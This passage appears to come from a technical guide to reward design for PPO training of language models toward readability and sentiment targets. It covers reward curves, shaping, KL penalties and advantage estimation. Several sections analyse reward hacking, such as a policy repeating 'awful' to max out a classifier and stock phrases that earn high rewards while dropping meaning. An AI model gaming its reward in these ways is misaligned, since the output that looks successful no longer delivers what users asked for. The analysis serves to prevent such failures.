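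The next table gives the reward at several distances from the target, and how much the reward would rise if the text were one point closer. It includes a width of 20 for comparison.

| Miss in FRE points | Reward, width 10 | Gain from one point closer | Reward, width 20 | Gain from one point closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.041 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.060 | 0.88 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.029 | 0.61 | 0.030 |
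| 30 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.025 |

The paper's claim that larger deviations are penalized disproportionately more holds only near the target. The reward curve is steepest one width away from its peak and then flattens, so the first 10 points of error lower the reward by 0.39, the next 10 by 0.47, and the 10 after that by 0.12. At a distance of 30 points, a one-point improvement raises the reward about a sixteenth as much as it does at 10. If a policy's texts all miss by 30 points or more, its reward is nearly the same whether it improves or gets worse.

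SFT kept most of Ribeiro and colleagues' texts out of this flat region. Before reinforcement learning, their model missed the requested score by 15 points on average. It had the most trouble with a target of 90, the easiest reading level, where its summaries averaged only 67.6. A summary with that score would earn a reward of 0.08. PPO nevertheless made its largest gains at this target, probably because the summaries varied, and one that scored 78 would have earned 0.49. A Gaussian reward can therefore work when the average text is more than two widths from the target, provided that some texts come closer.

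If none do, the simplest remedy is a wider curve. For a text 30 points from the target, a one-point improvement raises the reward about six times as much with a width of 20 as with a width of 10. The wider curve is less precise near the target, where a 5-point miss lowers the reward by only 0.03. Training could start with the wide curve and switch to the narrow one once most texts are within 20 points of the target.

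The same paper also used a linear score, 1 − |s − t|, in a separate method that steers word choice while the model writes, without reinforcement learning. This score rises by the same amount for each point closer to the target, at any distance. It would need rescaling as a PPO reward, because missing the target by 60 points gives a score of −59.

The reward's width, w, should not be much smaller than the judge's typical error. If the judge's errors are random and normally distributed with standard deviation e, the reward averaged over them is still a bell curve around the target, but its width is √(w² + e²) and its peak is w ÷ √(w² + e²). The regressor that Yanamoto and colleagues trained had a typical error of 1.8 grades. With w set to one grade, the effective width would be about 2.1 grades and the peak about 0.48. Halving w would narrow the effective width only to about 1.9 grades and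 would cut the peak to about 0.26, so the policy would get a weaker signal and hardly any extra precision.

### Squared error rescaled to a fixed range

Yanamoto and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and requested grades, e = (s − t)², and mapped it onto a range from −0.5 to 0.5:

R = 0.5 − (e − e_min) ÷ (e_max − e_min)

Here e_min and e_max are the smallest and largest errors. The smallest error earns 0.5 and the largest earns −0.5.

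Suppose the squared errors run from 0 to 36, where 36 is a miss of six grades. Misses of one to six grades then earn 0.47, 0.39, 0.25, 0.06, −0.19 and −0.5. The differences are largest far from the target, where the Gaussian is flat, and smallest close to it. The reward therefore suits a policy that starts far from the target, but it separates adjacent levels poorly, since moving from a one-grade miss to a perfect score adds only 0.03.

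The extremes also set the scale for all the other rewards. If one odd sentence misses the target by ten grades, e_max becomes 100, and a three-grade miss earns 0.41 instead of 0.25. If the program recomputed the extremes for every batch, the same sentence could earn different rewards in different batches. Using a fixed maximum and clipping larger errors to it prevents this.

The choice of zero matters because Yanamoto and colleagues trained with REINFORCE and multiplied each sentence's log-probability by its reward, without first subtracting a predicted reward. A positive reward raises the sentence's probability and a negative one lowers it. In the example, training still slightly raises the probability of a sentence four grades off target. Better sentences get a larger increase, so training can still move in the right direction, but the updates are noisier. PPO would compare the reward with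 the value network's prediction instead of zero, so it would lower the probability of a sentence four grades off target whenever the policy usually did better.

### Rewarding a band

Often the request is for a range. A teacher who asks for middle-school text probably doesn't care whether it scores 66 or 73. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, trained models to answer health misinformation for readers with low, medium or high health literacy. They assigned these readers FRE ranges of 80–100, 60–79 and 0–59, and rewarded any score in the right range with the difference between two sigmoids:

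R = σ((s − L) ÷ c) − σ((s − U) ÷ c)

L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band, and c controls how gradual the edges are. The first sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 around L, and the second cancels it around U. The researchers chose this shape over a strict constraint to give the model more freedom to write naturally. Their full reward also includes a simulated reader's rating. They trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several texts written for the same prompt and needs no value network.

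For the 60–79 band with c = 2, a score in the middle earns 0.98, a score of 60 earns 0.50, and scores of 55 and 50 earn 0.08 and 0.01. The reward is nearly flat inside the band and drops quickly outside, so it works like Romero's interval with softened edges. With c = 5, the same scores earn 0.74, 0.48, 0.26 and 0.12. Scores outside the band earn more, but the maximum falls because the two slopes overlap. The wide 0–59 band would still reach 0.995 with c = 5, so a perfect text would earn more for that target than for 60–79. Dividing by the value at the middle of the band makes every target peak at 1.

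A reward that is flat within the target band does little to push the policy past the band's edge. If the policy's texts start out too difficult for the 60–79 band, many may end up at 62 or 63, and a slightly different readability measure could place them below the band. The widest band also covers everything from a legal contract to a fairly ordinary newspaper article. A Gaussian reward is better when the exact level matters.

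### The sigmoid of a ranking score

The ranking judge that Li and colleagues trained already scores resemblance to one CEFR target, so no distance calculation is necessary. Their sentence-level reward is the sigmoid of that score r:

R = σ(r)

The zero point of a ranking score is arbitrary, but it affects the reward. Sentences scoring 1 and 2 earn rewards of 0.73 and 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores would raise the rewards to 0.998 and 0.999 and shrink the gap between them to about a hundredth of its size.

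Subtracting a reference score removes the arbitrary constant:

R = σ(r − r_ref)

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for ordinary preference rewards and calls it Preference as Reward (PAR). In that paper, r_ref is the reward model's score for the reference model's answer to the same prompt. A pairwise judge is trained so that the sigmoid of the difference between two texts' scores estimates the probability that the first text beats the second, so R estimates the probability that the policy's text beats the reference model's. R starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model.

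For a CEFR judge, r_ref could instead be the average score of expert-labelled sentences at the target level. A reward of 0.5 would then mean that the text scores about the same as a typical real example of that level. This is easier to interpret, but a policy whose initial outputs score far below those examples would start on the flat part of the curve.

### Evidence on reward shaping

Reward shaping means transforming a reward before the learning algorithm uses it. Fu and colleagues argue that a shaped reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. Large rewards make the returns vary more, so the value network has more trouble predicting them, and its errors lead to overly aggressive updates. Fu and colleagues also found that high rewards are easier to exploit than low ones, and concluded that the incentive to increase the reward should weaken as the reward rises.

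They tested this by fine-tuning Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using PPO and a reward model trained on preferences between chatbot answers. After one pass through the data, another language model compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's, with a correction for length. A policy that matched the SFT model would win half the time.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the SFT model |
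|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Standardised with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, probably because the limits move. As the policy's scores rise, they raise the running mean and, with it, the upper limit. Standardising has a similar weakness, since it always rewards a text for scoring above the recent average. The log-sigmoid, which has a fixed upper limit but no lower limit, did much better than either but still finished slightly below the SFT model.

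A comparison of curve shapes supports the second principle. A steep sigmoid shifted to the right is almost flat where training begins, and the run that used it had lower win rates early on and reward hacking later. A policy that starts in the tail of a Gaussian begins on a similarly flat part of the curve.

The contrast in the table is somewhat extreme. The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.005, and in another test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any reshaping. On a second dataset, unshaped PPO collapsed with two of four base models but trained steadily with Qwen3-4B-Base. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so when training stops matters less.

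All these experiments used rewards where higher is always better. Class probability, the Gaussian and the double sigmoid already have a fixed maximum and level off near the target, so they need no further transformation at the top. The results are more relevant to raw logits, log odds and unscaled distances. For the bounded rewards, the second principle is mainly a reason to check the policy's starting rewards. If most of its first texts score below about 0.05, a wider curve or more SFT will probably help more than longer training.

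### Standardising rewards within a batch

Many programs also standardise the rewards in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This cancels any fixed shift or rescaling, so a squared-error reward that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 gives the same standardised values as one of the same shape that runs from 0 to 100. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

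Standardising can undo the benefit of saturation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996. Three texts with nearly equal rewards then produce updates as large as three with very different rewards. The blogger djdumpling used PPO to make GPT-2 write negative film reviews. The reward was a classifier's probability of negative sentiment, standardised in each batch. Several runs ended with texts that scored above 0.99 by repeating words such as "awful" and "terrible", while a more natural complaint about a rushed film scored 0.84. djdumpling attributes this mainly to a weak KL penalty and stopping too late. Standardising may also have contributed, because it magnifies tiny differences between scores near the top.

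If texts for one target average 0.8 and texts for another average 0.1, standardising them together gives nearly every text for the second target a negative reward, including the best ones. The value network can correct for this once it has learned how rewards depend on the requested level, but computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each target avoids the problem from the start. A minimum standard deviation, such as 0.05 for a reward between 0 and 1, keeps negligible differences in reward from causing large updates.

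### Matching the reward to the judge

The recommendations below follow from the formulas and the experiments above. No study has compared all these rewards on the same task.

| Judge and request | Reward to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formula, exact score | Gaussian, with a width of half a level | Almost no signal beyond three widths |
| Readability formula or regressor, range of scores | Double sigmoid, divided by its value at mid-band | Texts gathering just inside the edge |
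| Regressor with large errors | Gaussian at least as wide as the typical error | Adjacent levels blurring together |
| Regressor, policy starting far from the target | Squared error with a fixed maximum, then a Gaussian | Little difference between near misses |
| Classifier, few and clearly distinct levels | Class probability | Saturation if the classifier is overconfident |
| Classifier, many ordered levels | Class probability with partial credit for neighbours | Texts settling on a neighbouring level |
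| Two-class classifier, positive or negative text | Log odds, clipped at both ends | Ever more extreme wording below the ceiling |
| Two-class classifier, neutral text | 4 − 2\|z\|, if no classifier with a neutral class is available | Mixed or meaningless text passing as neutral |
| Pairwise ranking model | Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | A reference far above the policy's first texts |

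## Adding rewards for meaning, fluency and vocabulary

A reward that depends only on a text's level does not penalize the policy for dropping the source's content. "Good food and service." is a plausible four-star review of almost any restaurant, and a policy that wrote it for every prompt would earn a high reward. Readability formulas even give better scores to sentences shortened by deletion. Deleting half of the 24-word sentence in the earlier example would raise its FRE as much as splitting it did, if the remaining words averaged the same number of syllables.

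In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, people judged summaries at the easiest reading level to be much less informative after PPO with a reward based only on FRE. Ribeiro and colleagues converted people's comparisons of the summaries into informativeness ratings, with every system starting at 25. The SFT model's summaries ended at 21.2, and the PPO model's ended at 7.9.

### Meaning

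Gu and colleagues rewarded similarity to the source using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words in context. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings. The formula in Gu and colleagues' paper is:

R = (1 ÷ |Y|) × Σ max Emb(y) · Emb(x)

For each word y in the generated text Y, the program finds the source word x with the most similar embedding. It then averages these similarities over all |Y| words.

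This is the precision half of BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, and it hardly penalizes omissions. Suppose the source is "The pasta was excellent, but we waited an hour" and the policy writes "The pasta was excellent." Every generated word has a close match in the source, so the score is near its maximum. The recall half compares each source word with the generated text, where "waited" and "hour" have no good match. Precision makes sense for summaries, which have to leave things out, but a rewrite that should keep everything needs recall too.

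Another approach tests whether sentences entail each other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) trained a model to simplify text for language learners in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Their program matches each source sentence with up to four consecutive generated ones, because a simplifier often splits long sentences. A small classifier checks for entailment in both directions. A match scores 1 if each side entails the other, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The shortened pasta review would score 0.5, because the source entails it but it doesn't entail the source.

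An entailment reward works better for readability than for sentiment. Turning a one-star review into a five-star review means contradicting it, so "The pasta was perfect" would score 0 against "The pasta was cold". Embedding similarity gives this pair a higher score because the sentences share most of their words and describe the same dish. But it can also give high scores to rewrites with factual errors, such as "Tuesday" in place of "Monday", because the two words have similar embeddings.

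### Vocabulary

A vocabulary reward can use a word list that gives each word a level. Jeong and colleagues collected 43,786 words from lists for the four languages' proficiency scales. Their score is the share of a text's content words at or below the target level, and words missing from the lists count as too hard. A text aimed at B1 scores 0.85 if 17 of its 20 content words are at B1 or below. Even strong models score poorly at the lowest levels. Texts from GPT-5.2, when prompted for English at A1, scored only 0.451.

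The reward is this score minus the source text's score. Training used GRPO, which only compares texts written for the same prompt, so the subtraction has no effect. It could help with PPO, because the value network would no longer have to predict how hard each source's vocabulary is.

Word lists don't exist for star ratings, but a program can derive typical vocabulary from labelled texts using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the collection:

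TF-IDF = (uses of the word ÷ words in the text) × ln(texts in the collection ÷ texts containing the word)

Suppose "outstanding" occurs in 20 of 1,000 reviews and "the" in 950. In a 50-word review that uses "outstanding" once and "the" three times, "outstanding" has a weight of 0.078 and "the" has a weight of 0.003. Software often uses slightly different versions of the formula.

Gu and colleagues combined all the texts at each level and computed one list of TF-IDF weights per level. They then measured the cosine similarity between a generated text's weights and each list. The similarity is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions and 0 when the texts share no weighted words. The softmax described earlier turns the similarities into a reward for the target level. Typical words include "big" and "hurt" for elementary school, "subsequently" and "furthermore" for college, "solid" and "tasty"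 for four stars, and "outstanding" and "incredible" for five.

This vocabulary reward controlled readability better than the FRE reward, even when readability was measured by FRE. With the vocabulary and meaning rewards, the average FRE score at each level was 5.55 points from its target, averaged over the four levels. The gap was 6.39 points with the FRE and meaning rewards, and 5.86 with all three. The advantage came entirely from the elementary and college levels, where the SFT model had not gone far enough and more extreme vocabulary helped. The FRE reward was slightly more accurate at the two middle levels. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences this small could be partly chance.

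TF-IDF ignores word order, so "outstanding" counts as praise even in "not outstanding". Gu and colleagues give the example of "busy", which can be a compliment or a complaint about a restaurant. They recommend keeping the classifier's reward for sentiment because the classifier takes context into account. Rewards based on word lists have a similar weakness, and a later section explains how a policy exploited a reward that counted words. Mustakova and Sorokin note that Li and colleagues' system for English learners combined a vocabulary reward with a sentence-level one.

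### Penalties for technical terms

Readability formulas can miss jargon, since a short medical term may be harder than a long everyday word. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained models to answer patients' health questions at a sixth-grade level, using this reward:

R = −(α × |g − 6| + β × ρ + γ × ν)

Here g is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, ρ is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, ν is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are weights. One version of the training also used the positions of medical terms to distribute the reward among an answer's words.

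The formula does not measure whether a non-trivial answer is complete. A model can reduce ρ by explaining a term in plain words or by leaving the subject out. When asked about cholesterol drugs, a trained model named statins but merged fibrates, niacin and several other classes into one vague sentence.

To measure such losses, the researchers had another language model answer multiple-choice questions using the generated answer as its reference. The table gives results from the version that distributes the reward among words, on questions that ask for advice.

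| Model | Grade level | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted for grade 6 | 5.2 | 2.7% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.4 | 1.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted for grade 6 | 3.6 | 2.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 5.3 | 0.9% | 75.5% |

A prompt had already made Llama's answers simple, and training mainly removed medical terms, which lowered accuracy. Qwen had been oversimplifying, so training moved its answers closer to grade 6 and raised accuracy. But when Qwen was not asked to write simply, it had reached 85.5% accuracy at about grade 8. A penalty for jargon therefore needs to be paired with a reward for completeness, especially in medicine.

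### Fluency

The KL penalty already protects fluency to some extent, but some researchers add a separate fluency reward. *RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a document editor with rewards for FRE, grammar and low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and awkward or ungrammatical wording usually raises it. But repetition and stock phrases can have very low perplexity, and good college-level prose may have higher perplexity than a simpler version. A perplexity reward can therefore make a demanding target level harder to reach.

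Jeong and colleagues instead had a larger language model compare each generated text with its source and rate its quality s, which they scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The instructions told it to mark down repeated templates and unnatural phrasing. The reward is:

R = max(1 − ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − a))², 0) − b × J

The constant a is the quality below which the first part is zero. If a is 0.5, ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.96, 0.64 and 0, so a drop in quality lowers this part more when the text is already poor. J measures how much the above-level words in the source and the generated text overlap, and b is the weight of this penalty. The penalty discourages copying, which would otherwise be an easy way to score well on both fluency and meaning.

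### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine these rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. Gu and colleagues used:

R = 0.5 × level + 0.3 × vocabulary + 0.2 × meaning

They gave larger weights to more important rewards and did not search for the best values, because that would have taken a lot of compute. They also ran no experiment without the meaning reward, because preserving meaning was not their main concern. The reward's contribution is therefore unknown.

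With these weights, halving the meaning score from 1 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.1. Raising the level score from 0 to 1 adds 0.5, and matching the target vocabulary can add another 0.3. An increase of 0.2 in the classifier's probability for the target rating would offset the loss from halving the meaning score.

The imbalance can be larger than the difference in weights, because each part's influence also depends on how much its score varies. Raw BERTScores often fall in a narrow range. In Ribeiro and colleagues' main results, average similarity to human-written summaries ranged from 0.856 to 0.882 across all systems and levels. Suppose the level score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across a batch, and the meaning score 0.02. After weighting, these become 0.15 and 0.004, so meaning has almost no effect on which texts PPO favors. It helps to measure each score's spread on the starting policy's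 texts and rescale the scores before choosing weights.

In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro and colleagues tested different weights for combining their FRE reward with BS-Fact, the BERTScore precision of the summary against the source article. They did this with both PPO and lookahead, their word-steering method. FactCC is a classifier that checks whether a summary agrees with its source, and higher scores are better.

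| Weights | FRE miss, PPO | FactCC, PPO | FRE miss, lookahead | FactCC, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRE only | 11.9 | 0.64 | 4.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 FRE, 0.35 BS-Fact | 13.3 | 0.65 | 6.72 | 0.59 |
| 0.35 FRE, 0.65 BS-Fact | 15.2 | 0.64 | 9.33 | 0.63 |
| BS-Fact only | 15.2 | 0.64 | 16.23 | 0.68 |

With lookahead, each step towards BS-Fact improved consistency and weakened control. With PPO, control also weakened, but FactCC barely changed. The paper concludes that optimizing only for readability gave the worst factual consistency, but its PPO figures don't support this.

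The last two PPO rows are also strangely similar, even though a 35% weight on FRE should have had some effect. Both miss the target by about as much as the SFT model did on the test set, so perhaps neither run moved far from its starting point. The ablation is stronger evidence that a factuality term can cancel the gain in control than that it makes PPO's summaries more factual.

### Weights that change during training

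With fixed weights, a policy can keep improving on the easiest part of the reward and neglect the rest. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) addressed this for pairs of styles, such as negative and informal. They trained Llama 2 7B using PPO, with a classifier for each style. For each text, their method computes how sensitive each classifier's loss is to a change in its output, and gives the most weight to the style whose loss is most sensitive.

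With two-class classifiers, each style's weight is proportional to its shortfall, which is the probability the classifier gives to the other class. If the target styles are negative and informal, and a text scores 90% for negative and 60% for informal, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.4. The weights sum to 1, so they are 0.2 and 0.8. In the simpler of the paper's two formulas, the reward is the weighted sum of the classifier scores. Using probabilities as the scores gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. A text with 75% for both styles would earn 0.75. Equal fixed weights would give both texts 0.75, so the changing weights favor texts that score evenly on both styles.

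Anyone reusing the method should check which formula the code implements. The paper's other version multiplies the weight by one minus the probability and makes the result negative when the probability is below 50%. With a fixed weight, a text at 51% would then get a higher reward than one at 99%.

Dynamic weighting produced both requested styles in 60.25% of texts, compared with 34.1% for the untrained model. Fixed weights reached 52.65% with the classifiers' logits and 56.8% with a simple score of 1 or −1 for each style, so dynamic weighting beat the best fixed scheme by about 3.5 percentage points. These percentages were measured with the same classifiers that supplied the rewards. For negative and formal text, the simple scores did better on formality, while dynamic weighting did better on negativity. Human raters preferred dynamic weighting to logits, but they did not compare it with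 the simple scores.

de Langis and colleagues also found that training for style could change the factual claims in a model's text. Their reward had no term for meaning. The same weighting could in principle raise the weight of meaning whenever it falls behind, though they tested only styles with discrete classes.

### Sums, products and thresholds

Changing how the scores combine can protect meaning more reliably than adjusting their weights. The table compares three hypothetical rewrites. The first sum uses Gu and colleagues' weights, with the vocabulary score assumed to equal the level score. The threshold reward equals the level score if the meaning score is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise.

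| Rewrite | Level | Meaning | Sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum, equal weights | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, wrong level | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Stock phrase at the target level | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Reasonable on both | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The stock phrase scores higher than the balanced rewrite under the first sum, as it would under any sum that gives level more than two-thirds of the weight. The balanced rewrite scores higher under the other three rewards.

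A weighted sum is the safest start when the policy scores badly on one part of the reward, because improving either part still raises the total. It also limits the effect of a noisy judge, since one mistaken score of 0 doesn't cancel the other scores. A product is better when a text is useless without both qualities and the starting policy already has moderate scores on each. If the level score starts near 0, a product gives almost no reward for preserving meaning.

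A threshold suits requirements with a clear minimum. Simplifying a text means changing its words, so pushing similarity to 1 encourages copying, whereas a threshold requires only enough similarity. Like Romero's interval, a hard threshold does not reward outputs that get closer but still fall short. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the shortfall fixes this.

Parkar and colleagues combined a weighted sum with minimums of 0.85 for embedding similarity to the original document and 0.80 for length. The length minimum directly limits deletion. With the meaning constraint, the editor preserved 93% of the content, compared with 62% without it, and average FRE still rose from 49.8 to 59.4. Their policy only chose where to insert, delete or replace words, while a frozen model supplied the new wording, so the same minimums may work less well for a policy that writes the whole text. Suitable values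 also depend on the similarity measure. The easiest way to set them is to score rewrites that human readers have judged acceptable.

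## Running PPO with one reward per text

PPO receives one number for each finished text, even when the reward has several parts, and must turn that number into changes in the probability of every word. The first step below happens once, and the others repeat until training ends.

1. Start from the SFT model and save a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Draw source texts, pair each with a target level, and write the target into the prompt.
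3. Let the policy generate a text for each prompt.
4. Run the judge on the finished texts and compute each text's reward for its own target.
5. Calculate the KL penalty for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.
6. Estimate each token's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the outcome was than the value network predicted before the policy chose that token.
7. Update the policy and the value network several times on this batch.

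The second step needs care when levels are unevenly represented. The news summaries that Gu and colleagues sorted by readability included 176,262 at middle-school level and 6,459 at college level. If targets followed these proportions, only about 2% of prompts would target college level. For SFT, the researchers instead made 4,000 synthetic rewrites for each target level. They also never used a source's own level as its target, so copying the source was never correct.

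### The KL penalty for each token

The reward for token t is:

r(t) = [R if t is the last token, otherwise 0] − β × ln(π(t) ÷ π_ref(t))

R is the reward for the whole text, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. π(t) and π_ref(t) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Suppose the policy gives "amazing" a probability of 6% and the reference model gives it 2%. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 3, is 1.10, so with β = 0.05, choosing the word reduces the policy's reward by 0.055. If the policy made the word half as likely as the reference model does, choosing it would add 0.035 to the reward. Averaged over texts sampled from the policy, the total penalty is at least as large as the total bonus.

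This guarantee fails if the program samples from different probabilities than it uses in the formula. Suppose the policy gives "good" 90% and one other word 10%, while the reference model gives them 95% and 5%. The true divergence is 0.02. If the program samples only the most probable word, the policy always writes "good" and the estimated divergence is −0.05, which turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting from the reference model. Gu and colleagues list settings that restrict sampling to the 50 most probable tokens and the top 95% of the probability, which can cause this error if the penalty uses the full distribution. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted safer word choices than plain sampling gives, but they divided the model's logits by a temperature below 1 and used the result as the starting policy, so the sampling and the formula used the same probabilities.

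The penalty also has to compare the two models on the same text. The formula printed by Li and colleagues uses the policy's probability for its own simplification and the reference model's probability for a different one that the reference model wrote, so its average isn't a KL divergence. This may be a notation error, since they trained with TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, which has a standard KL penalty.

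### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

With no discount, the penalties for a text's tokens add up to β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of the complete text y. For a given prompt, PPO is therefore trying to maximize:

J = Σ π(y) × [R(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

The sum runs over all possible texts. To find the best policy, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

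Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives:

J = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π = π*. The ideal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by exp(R ÷ β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

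The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two texts by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is at most e^(1/β), which is about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. At the smaller β, a text that the reference model would almost never write can become more likely than an ordinary one.

Most differences in reward are smaller. In the four-star example from the first section, "Good food and service." earned 0.6 and "Amazing food and perfect service!!" earned 0.15. The ideal policy would multiply the odds in favor of the first text by about 2.5 with β = 0.5 and by about 8,100 with β = 0.05. PPO may change the odds by much less in either case, because a run ends after a limited number of updates.

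Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10, so a β copied from another project is a useful guide only if the two projects' rewards have a similar range.

By the same formula, the policy scores higher on J than the reference model only if its average reward has risen by more than β times the KL divergence. With β = 0.05, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 offsets a KL divergence of up to 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 6 nats, a typical text from the policy is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

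Even with the same β, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here e is the relative error, (KL − target) ÷ target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2. If the divergence is 50% too high, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 such steps, so the controller can't stop a sudden collapse.

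### How the reward reaches earlier words

The judge's reward arrives at the last token, but the word that decided it may have come first. PPO assigns credit with generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ(t+2) + …

V(t) is the value network's prediction of the remaining reward just before token t, and is zero once the text has ended. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. δ(t) measures how much the expected reward changed when the policy chose token t. The advantage A(t) adds up this change and the later ones, and λ sets how quickly the weight on later changes shrinks.

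For example, the text "Amazing food and perfect service!!" has a four-star target and gets a final reward of 0.15. This example assumes that the value network predicts 0.50 before the first word, and it leaves out the KL penalty and the discount. The predictions in the table are hypothetical.

| Word | Prediction after it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
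| Amazing | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| food | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| and | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| perfect | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| service | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| !! | Text ends, reward 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With λ = 0, only words that changed the prediction get a nonzero advantage, which is ideal if the value network is right. With λ = 1, each word's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that word. This doesn't depend on later predictions, but harmless words such as "food" can be penalized for what follows them. The usual value, 0.95, is close to the λ = 1 case.

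At the start of training, the value network has not learned which openings lead to good scores. If it predicts the same value at every token, the only prediction error occurs at the last token. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, a token 30 places earlier receives 21% of that error, and one 255 places earlier receives almost nothing. The opening words of a long text therefore get little useful training signal until the value network learns to predict scores from them.

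A discount below 1 weakens the reward further. With γ = 0.99, the final reward keeps 74% of its value over 30 tokens and 8% over 256. The KL penalty on the first token isn't delayed, so near the start of a 256-token text the penalty weighs about 13 times as much against the final reward as it would without a discount. The reference model then influences the opening much more than the ending.

The discount also favors short texts. A 30-token rewrite with a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.52 when the policy starts writing, while a 60-token rewrite with a reward of 0.8 is worth only 0.44. This adds to the incentive to drop content and makes levels that need longer explanations harder to reach. If rewards are negative, as in the penalty formula for medical answers, the discount favors longer texts instead. Games and robot tasks that run indefinitely need a discount to keep total rewards finite, but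 generated texts have a maximum length, so γ = 1 is the better default.

### The clipped update

PPO then adjusts the policy to increase this average over all tokens in the batch:

L = average of min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the token's advantage, and q is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The clip function limits q to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2.

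Suppose "Amazing" had a probability of 10% and an advantage of −0.32. The update lowers the probability, but once it falls below 8%, further reductions no longer improve the formula's value. This limit doesn't apply when the probability moves in the wrong direction, because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values. If updates for other words push "Amazing" up to 15%, the unclipped value is lower, so the formula still favors reducing the word's probability.

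Because the limit is relative, the probabilities of rare words change slowly. If a word has a probability of 0.1%, the objective gives no incentive to raise it above 0.12% within one batch, but ten such batches could take it to 0.6%.

The value network trains at the same time as the policy, usually by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It can be smaller than the policy. To save memory, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paired a GPT-2-large policy with a GPT-2-base value network in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

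### Published settings

The next table compares the settings Gu and colleagues used with those Ziegler and colleagues used for style tasks and with the defaults in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for PPO in TRL.

| Setting | Gu and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Hugging Face defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum new tokens | 256 | 24 | 53 |
| Texts per batch | 512 | 1,024 | Set by the user |
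| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000141 | 0.000003 |
| KL weight β | 0.05 at the start | Fixed or adjusted | 0.05 |
| Target KL | 6 | Varied | None |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | Library default | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | Library default | 0.2 |
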